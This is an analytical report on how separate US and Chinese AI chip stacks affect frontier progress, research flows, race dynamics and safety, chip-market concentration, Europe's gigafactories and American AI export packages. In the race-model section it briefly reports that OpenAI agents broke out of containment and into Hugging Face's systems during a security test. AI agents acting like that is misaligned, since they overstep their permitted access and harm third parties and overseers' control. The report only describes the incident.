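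Companies that make chipmaking equipment are more exposed than Nvidia to the loss of Chinese sales. Applied Materials, the largest American one, earned 37 per cent of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year, mostly from machines for making less advanced chips, which it could still sell there. A wider ban would reduce the revenue that funds research for the chip factories of the 2030s. Nvidia could replace its Chinese customers because accelerators were in short supply, but that shortage would not make up for equipment makers' lost sales as directly.

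#### Where the chips go instead

While chips are scarce, American laboratories gain slightly more computing power from the chips that do not go to China. Prices may also fall, because Chinese companies no longer bid for the same chips.

The relief depends on how many chips China would have bought. An H200 contains one large piece of silicon and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while a B200 contains two pieces of silicon and eight stacks. The parts in the roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia sold to China in its last quarter of licensed sales would therefore make at most 40,000 B200s. McGuire's forecast implies that Nvidia makes about 1.7 million chips a quarter in 2026, so these would be just over 2 per cent of that output. The capacity that Chinese companies rented abroad is also small by American standards. If it was a quarter of China's computing power, and America has 16 times as much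 computing power as China, it would raise America's total by 1.6 per cent and bring the frontier forward by about two days.

Unrestricted sales to China could have left American laboratories with fewer chips. McGuire feared that China might buy 3 million H200s in 2026. Those chips contain enough silicon for 1.5 million B200s, or 22 per cent of the chips he expected Nvidia to make that year. If American laboratories had lost the same share of their computing power, frontier development would have been delayed by about a month. The true delay would have been shorter, because they would have kept the chips they already owned. If chips were plentiful, restricting sales to China would not increase American laboratories' supply.

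### Fewer shared ideas, and two searches instead of one

Many AI research ideas have moved between the United States and China, in both directions. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published the residual connection, which makes very deep networks trainable by letting information skip layers. Google's Transformer and the language models built on it all use residual connections. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, published Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Within months the Chinese company Moonshot adapted Muon to larger models, reported that it halved the computing power needed for a given result, and published its code for anyone to use.

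China's contribution has grown since 2015. Lang and colleagues attribute about a third of the most-cited 10 per cent of AI papers to China, more than to the United States. Chip controls do not stop American laboratories from reading public papers, though losing access to the Chinese ones would be a considerable loss. Joint work is more vulnerable. Stanford's AI Index of 2023 found that the United States and China collaborated on more AI papers than any other pair of countries. They produced about four times as many joint papers in 2021 as in 2010, but growth had slowed to 2 per cent by 2021.

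Biomedicine offers some evidence of what happens when governments discourage international collaboration. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health began investigating American scientists' links with China. Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues then became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, especially after accounting for the papers' influence. AI differs from biomedicine because much of its best work happens inside companies that never collaborated across the Pacific.

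The movement of researchers probably matters more to the leading bloc than joint papers do. The think tank MacroPolo examined the backgrounds of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Most of those from China appear to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, reported in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked in America in 2019 were still there.

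Whether new Chinese graduates will keep coming to the United States is less certain. They can now find good jobs at home, and a Hoover Institution study of researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. If graduates stopped coming, American laboratories would lose talent that they could only partly replace by spending more money, and this could slow them more than any change so far in Nvidia's sales. The effect would take years to appear, and the figures do not show it so far.

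A split also has a possible benefit. Suppose a search for a better chip or training method has a 30 per cent chance of success. Two independent searches have a

1 − 0.7² = 0.51

chance that at least one succeeds. Developers in a single market tend to copy whatever already works, while engineers without Nvidia's chips have to try something else. Huawei's large optical networks came out of such a search.

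The gain is smaller than the formula implies. Google, AMD and Amazon were already designing alternatives to Nvidia's chips, so the split adds one more search to several already under way. Chinese and American engineers also read the same papers and often have the same ideas. The leading bloc benefits from a discovery in the other bloc only if it learns of it. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their methods, perhaps because of the draft export licences, the world would fund two searches but each bloc would get only the results of its own.

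### Rivalry and safety

The losses so far would delay the frontier by days or weeks, so even a modest increase in effort by American laboratories could outweigh them. Some evidence suggests that Chinese competition has this effect. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases". Rivalry with China also helps companies get what they need from the government. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, the White House promised faster permits for data centres.

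A laboratory can release a finished model sooner without having developed it any faster. American laboratories also have strong reasons to hurry that don't depend on China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and each usually has an American rival much closer behind it than the Chinese laboratories, which trail by about half a year. China probably affects the pace more through politics, where it weakens the case for regulation and strengthens the case for building.

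Political rivalry can also slow the leader. According to Lang and colleagues, Anthropic delayed the public launch of its Claude Mythos model because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, then released a version with extra safeguards in June 2026. Days later, the American government used export controls to order the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer. A government that regards models as strategic assets may therefore reduce the revenue and user feedback that help its own companies advance.

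#### A model of a race

Rivalry may affect safety more than speed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper that many later arguments about AI races build on. In their model, several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

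A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by another team at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore does not try to overtake as long as

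s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it in front, which is its lead divided by the enmity between the competitors (Δ / e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If export controls widen the lead to 0.3, the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.75, the chance remains 60 per cent.

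This helps explain why people who worry about dangerous AI disagree over chip controls. One side thinks mainly about the larger lead and the other about the greater hostility, and in the model only the ratio between them matters. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A follower that knows it is close has a reason to take risks, and the leader has to respond. If so, the published rankings that show China half a year behind could do some harm.

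The model assumes that the winner takes everything, that a disaster hurts all teams equally, that teams cannot make binding agreements, and that cutting safety always saves time. The last assumption looks doubtful after July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. This weak containment delayed OpenAI, which paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Laboratories also compete repeatedly, and customers may leave one that has a serious accident. Where these things are true, the model leaves out selfish reasons for a laboratory to be careful.

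### Calls to slow down in 2026

The case for going slower gained unusual support in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. It also reported that Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, endorsed the essay. Neither Anthropic's commitment nor Altman's depended on China. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

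Anthropic's policy shows how competition limits promises to pause AI development. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to the news site Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves similarly, although Anthropic's competitor could just as well be an American company, such as OpenAI, as a Chinese one, such as DeepSeek.

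The two governments took a step towards coordination in the same month. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 26 September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His statement is compatible with the incident channel, which helps each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack but does not require either to train fewer or smaller models. In the race model, the channel might reduce enmity without revealing much about capabilities.

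An agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach, but the leading bloc can slow down somewhat on its own. OpenAI's two-week pause was about a twelfth of a six-month lead over China, and other American laboratories kept working during it. If all American laboratories stopped for six months and Chinese laboratories continued at their usual pace, the lead would be gone. But Chinese progress would probably slow too, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from.

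A larger lead would leave room for a longer pause, but only if American leaders believed they had one. Many might not, because, as Qian noted, commentators often describe China as catching up. Separate stacks may deepen this doubt, because American officials know less about what Huawei produces than about what Nvidia sold, and a government unsure of its rival's strength tends to assume the worst.

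## How separate stacks change who can reach the frontier

Separate stacks can increase the number of competitors worldwide while reducing it within a bloc. A Chinese chipmaker that would lose its customers to Nvidia in an open market keeps them in a protected one. But within a bloc, the largest buyers get most of the scarce chips, and the fixed costs of moving software and complying with rules are hardest on small firms.

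### Chinese chipmakers without Nvidia

The research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia had 34 per cent of the market and Huawei 28. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more accelerators than they had a year earlier.

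IDC's figure for Nvidia's share is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's statement that it had fallen to zero. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. It also counted every chip equally, regardless of how powerful it was.

Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized sellers that would give the same concentration. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia had about 64 per cent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2025 and Huawei about 16. For a market without Nvidia, the table uses a Morgan Stanley projection for 2026 from The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. The projection gives Huawei 62 per cent of the domestic market, Cambricon 14, and Alibaba and Baidu about 5 each.

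| Chinese accelerator market | Nvidia | Huawei | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 64% | 16% | 2.3 |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | 4.9 |
| Without Nvidia, on Morgan Stanley's shares | 0% | 62% | 2.4 |

Competition in China was strongest when Nvidia was losing its lead but had not yet left the market. If the stacks separate completely, Huawei could dominate the Chinese market about as much as Nvidia did in 2025. The world would still have a second large supplier, but Chinese customers would have little more choice than before.

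Protection helped some Chinese chipmakers more than others. Cambricon lost money for years before its revenue grew more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, as Chinese companies looked for substitutes for Nvidia. Moore Threads, which Nvidia's former head in China founded in 2020, raised 8 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in December 2025. Its shares rose more than fivefold on the first day, although it has yet to sell chips on the scale of Huawei or Cambricon. Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin would probably exist in an open market too, because their parent companies began designing chips before the 2022 controls, and Google and Amazon design their own chips without protection.

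Each new chipmaker also adds to the work of developing software. Huawei has CANN, and Moore Threads has an equivalent called MUSA. According to The Next Web, developers may have to support several Chinese platforms at once. A laboratory that buys chips from three makers may have to tune its kernels three times, which is hardest for small laboratories.

### Who gets Huawei's chips

Reuters reported that after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about orders for the Ascend 950, and companies that rent out chips competed with them. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* lists the largest buyers but does not name its source. In its list, the state-owned telephone company China Mobile comes first with 47 billion yuan in contracts, followed by ByteDance, China Telecom and DeepSeek. The top three contracts total 112.8 billion yuan (about $17 billion).

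Huawei expected to earn only about $12 billion from AI chips in all of 2026. The contracts may run over several years and include servers and networks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The listed contract values may also be too high. CFi.CN's *昇腾超节点放量加速* (2026) puts China Mobile's two tenders at about 30 billion yuan for 72,600 cards. Even at that lower figure, the three buyers' contracts total $14 billion. The buyers have probably reserved a large part of Huawei's early supply, but the exact share is unknown without a public figure for total Ascend 950 sales.

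DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. That is 16 per cent of the million chips in McGuire's median case for Huawei in 2026, although delivery may take more than a year. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

UDN reports that some companies that turned to Ascend in the autumn of 2026 must wait until the second half of 2027 for delivery. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that prices quoted for 950DT cards rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, mainly because memory became more expensive.

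A very large company can look for chips elsewhere. ByteDance reportedly plans to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a small Shanghai designer (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). It is also preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year by 2030 on substrates, the boards on which manufacturers mount chips (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*). Huawei and Hygon are competing for the same substrates, and a start-up cannot reserve supplies the way ByteDance can.

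The telecom companies may reduce the effect, because they rent out much of the computing power they buy. A small laboratory that cannot get chips from Huawei might still rent them from China Mobile. Ownership of the chips is therefore more concentrated than their use, but the size of the difference depends on what these companies charge and which customers they serve first.

### How many laboratories a bloc can support

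The number of frontier projects that a supply of chips can support is roughly

n = f × T / m

where T is the number of chips, f the share available for developing new models and m the number that one project needs. Cunningham thinks a project on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class for much of a year. If Huawei makes a million such chips and a fifth of them go to model development, they can support two to four projects. If output doubles in the next year while the computing power for a frontier model grows 4.2-fold, the same calculation gives only one or two.

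The fifth is an assumption, and the formula leaves out China's Nvidia chips, other Chinese makers and better algorithms. Laboratories can also settle for staying a little further behind. Even so, fewer laboratories can keep up unless supply grows as fast as the frontier's requirements.

The number of Chinese laboratories near the frontier had not visibly fallen by late 2026. Nobody publishes an agreed count, but DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot were all fairly close to the frontier, and Alibaba and Meituan had trained very large models. China thus still had at least three serious contenders and perhaps five. 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Zhipu has built a data centre of about 1 gigawatt with Chinese chips and uses the finished part to train its models. All of these laboratories developed their 2026 models before the November rule on remote access, so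 any decline in their number would appear only in 2027 or later.

The best evidence on compliance costs comes from another industry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. Shortly after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers. They mostly dropped smaller ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent. The number of suppliers per site recovered by the end of the year, so part of the effect was temporary.

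Rules on AI chips may have a similar effect on cloud companies. A large American provider already has lawyers and systems for checking who owns its customers, while a small one in Singapore has to acquire them or turn away Chinese customers. Chip sellers have told some small providers to turn those customers away.

The split between stacks has contributed little to concentration among American laboratories. Hyperscale customers provided 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, mainly because they can spend more than anyone else. Chinese open-weight models even give American laboratories' customers an alternative, which limits what those laboratories can charge for older capabilities.

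### Suppliers that neither bloc has replaced

The American stack still depends on ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, on TSMC, and on the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Chinese stack has relied on most of them too, and SMIC still prints circuits with ASML's older machines.

China is trying to replace them all. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The official goal was to produce them by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. According to Huxiu, Huawei's Yu Chengdong said in October 2026 that such machines were still under development and that China's advanced factories could not supply enough chips for both phones and AI.

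Lupa.cz, a Czech technology site, places China's CXMT one to two generations behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects the shortage of HBM to keep Huawei from catching up with Nvidia's output by 2030. Chipmakers also depend on lesser-known suppliers such as Japan's Ajinomoto, which makes almost all of the insulating film in advanced chip substrates.

If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's Taiwanese factories for a year, American laboratories would keep their existing chips but get very few new ones. SMIC could continue production as long as it had spare parts and materials, and Huawei would become one of the world's largest suppliers of new accelerators. But Huawei's computing output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so it could replace very little of the lost supply, and China would probably keep most of that. For now, the second supply chain therefore protects mainly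 China.

A complete Chinese supply chain would also end the Netherlands' leverage over China through ASML. SMIC and CXMT would become chokepoints inside China.

### Europe's place

Europe controls the narrowest chokepoint in the industry but depends on foreign companies for most of its AI. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, according to a June 2026 European Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

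The Commission's main answer is the AI gigafactory, a data centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the power of the data centres now operating in the EU. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for seven, offering €10 billion in public money and hoping to attract €20 billion in private investment. At their 2026 rate, the top American technology companies invest that combined €30 billion in about 16 days. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would need 700,000 chips, about five weeks of the output that McGuire forecast for Nvidia in 2026.

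A gigafactory would still be large enough for serious training. The tender requires operators to split capacity equally between training and running models. If the chips were GB300s, a European laboratory with the right data and engineers could use the training half to produce a model like Kimi K3 in about five days, by Cunningham's estimate.

The money and the customers are less certain. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only €1 billion of the EU's own €5 billion share is available, and that the rest depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that politicians have not yet agreed on. Eighteen of the 27 governments have pledged about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government declined to contribute because it had no room in its budget.

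Few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to a report relayed by Fakti.bg and based on participants in the bidding. Industry experts estimate that about 30 per cent of current demand is for training and 70 per cent for use, rather than the required equal split. Governments can fill part of the gap by buying computing time themselves. Open Future, in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), describes this as using public money to guarantee demand, and doubts that it will deliver the promised sovereignty. More customers for training would require more European laboratories like Mistral, which a data centre alone does not create.

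The Commission's emphasis has accordingly shifted from training models towards using AI. In September 2025, Ursula von der Leyen presented the gigafactories as places where start-ups would train their next generation of models. On 30 November 2026, at the launch of a blueprint for industrial AI, she talked mainly about getting AI into hospitals, factories and farms. The Commission had brought the blueprint forward from March 2027 because AI was developing so fast, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026).

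Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* quotes von der Leyen as saying that Europe may be behind in building frontier models and "we need to speed up here". The blueprint also proposes raising the EU's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on AI supercomputers, the EU and all other countries outside the United States and China together had about a tenth of the computing power. If the world's AI computing power grew 16-fold by 2030, the EU's would have to grow at least 24-fold to reach the target.

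Europe's plans do not amount to a third full stack. The gigafactories will run on American chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Europe has its own accelerator designers, including the Dutch company Axelera AI, but in 2025 an EU programme awarded Axelera at most €61.6 million for a data-centre chip. The Commission's plans would give Europe more control over clouds and models, but it would still buy chips, the most important component, abroad. This is cheaper than China's approach, but it leaves European laboratories dependent on American export policy for access to the frontier.

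### Complete American packages for export

Most countries will never build their own stack and have to choose among other people's. The American AI Exports Program tries to make the choice easy by offering everything at once. Its packages have five layers, as Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains:

- chips, servers and related infrastructure
- systems for preparing and labelling data
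- AI models
- security
- applications for fields such as education and healthcare

Consortia of companies apply to offer a package. A "pre-set" consortium covers all five layers and keeps a standing offer for any suitable buyer, while an "on-demand" one forms for a particular deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires. Foreign companies may join unless they are in China or under Chinese control. A package meets the test for American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware value comes from the United States, so the rest can include Taiwanese and South Korean parts.

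Consortia approved under the American AI Exports Program still need export licences, but they may get priority when officials review them, priority access to federal credit, and diplomatic help with foreign governments, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

The department chose 33 consortia in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Only 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*). A smaller supplier can join a consortium, but one that stays outside lacks priority licensing and may find it harder to compete.

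Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme's rules partly address this by favouring markets where American support could decide a contest with a Chinese supplier. It won't be clear whether the chosen packages win such contests until countries start to buy them.

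### Huawei's limited sales abroad

For now, Huawei offers less competition than the programme's designers might fear. According to Huxiu, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend could not come close to meeting Chinese demand and that the company had no plan for a full expansion abroad. Christophe Batiard, Huawei's technology chief for Europe, told Lupa.cz that the company did not currently plan to sell its AI chips and servers there because it had to serve China first.

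Huawei can reach foreign customers without shipping chips to them. In November 2026, a cluster of Ascend 950DTs opened in Shantou, on China's southern coast, to answer requests from abroad, which Chinese officials call exporting tokens. World Journal's *中國首個Token出海算力集群 汕頭啟用* reports that Huawei supplied the chips, China Telecom provides the building and undersea cables, and a third company, Tianyima, paid for the cluster and runs it.

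ServerNews puts the cost at 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, which would buy about 2,400 cards at China Mobile's average price. The arrangement avoids both countries' main restrictions because it doesn't send American chips beyond US control or Chinese model weights out of China. But it suits only customers willing to send their data to China, and it uses chips in Shantou that Chinese laboratories then cannot have.

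Huawei's position could change over a longer period. Lupa.cz compares Chinese AI chips with earlier industries in which Asian manufacturers grew strong at home before selling cheaply abroad. Countries that buy American packages in 2027 may have a real alternative when they replace the hardware in the early 2030s.

### Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

Malaysia benefited from both sides by hosting American chips for Chinese tenants. Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026) traces ByteDance's presence in the state of Johor to a data centre that opened in October 2022. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Together, the chips would have a total processing performance of about 1.3 billion, more than 100 times the threshold in the November rule.

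The business of renting Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers now depends on American licences. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) describes a freeze in lending to these data centres. Malaysian operators may have to find other tenants, probably at somewhat lower rents.

Switching to Huawei would be difficult. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for a national AI system. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The country would have risked its access to Nvidia for very few chips. Two months later, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, a concession to US concerns about smuggling.

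The United Arab Emirates chose American hardware earlier and more openly. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would allow the Emirates up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, which is half the number of chips Huawei would make in 2026 in McGuire's median case.

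Actual permission came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. American officials decide how many chips even the Emirates receive, despite the country's money, energy and close ties to Washington. The Emirates could still train large models with that many chips, which very few countries outside the three blocs can do.

### Chinese models on American chips

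Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have not kept out Chinese software through their choice of hardware. Huxiu reports that Alibaba Cloud opened two more data centres in Johor in June 2026, bringing its total in Malaysia to five, and plans to expand in the Emirates. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen and served on chips from the American company Cerebras. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen.

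For such countries, open weights are the cheapest way to get near the frontier. A national laboratory can skip pre-training and use its limited computing power to adapt an existing model to local languages or a particular skill. The resulting model will be at least as far behind the frontier as the Chinese model it started from, but much closer than any model the laboratory could have trained from scratch.

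Mixed use also gives Chinese developers a commercial reason to stay compatible with Nvidia. Huxiu reports that Zhipu has agreements to share revenue with foreign cloud companies, and that Moonshot offers its models through Amazon's cloud. Both earn money abroad only if their models run well on the chips in foreign data centres. A buyer of a complete American package can technically run Qwen on it too.

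This connection could weaken even if no government forbids it. As Chinese laboratories do more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips, they may publish fast code for those chips first and leave the Nvidia version to others. The models' weights would still run on American hardware, but each request would cost more until someone optimized the code for it. DeepSeek's code for V4.1 Flash supports both Nvidia's Blackwell and Ascend, so its foreign users did not yet face that extra cost at the end of 2026.
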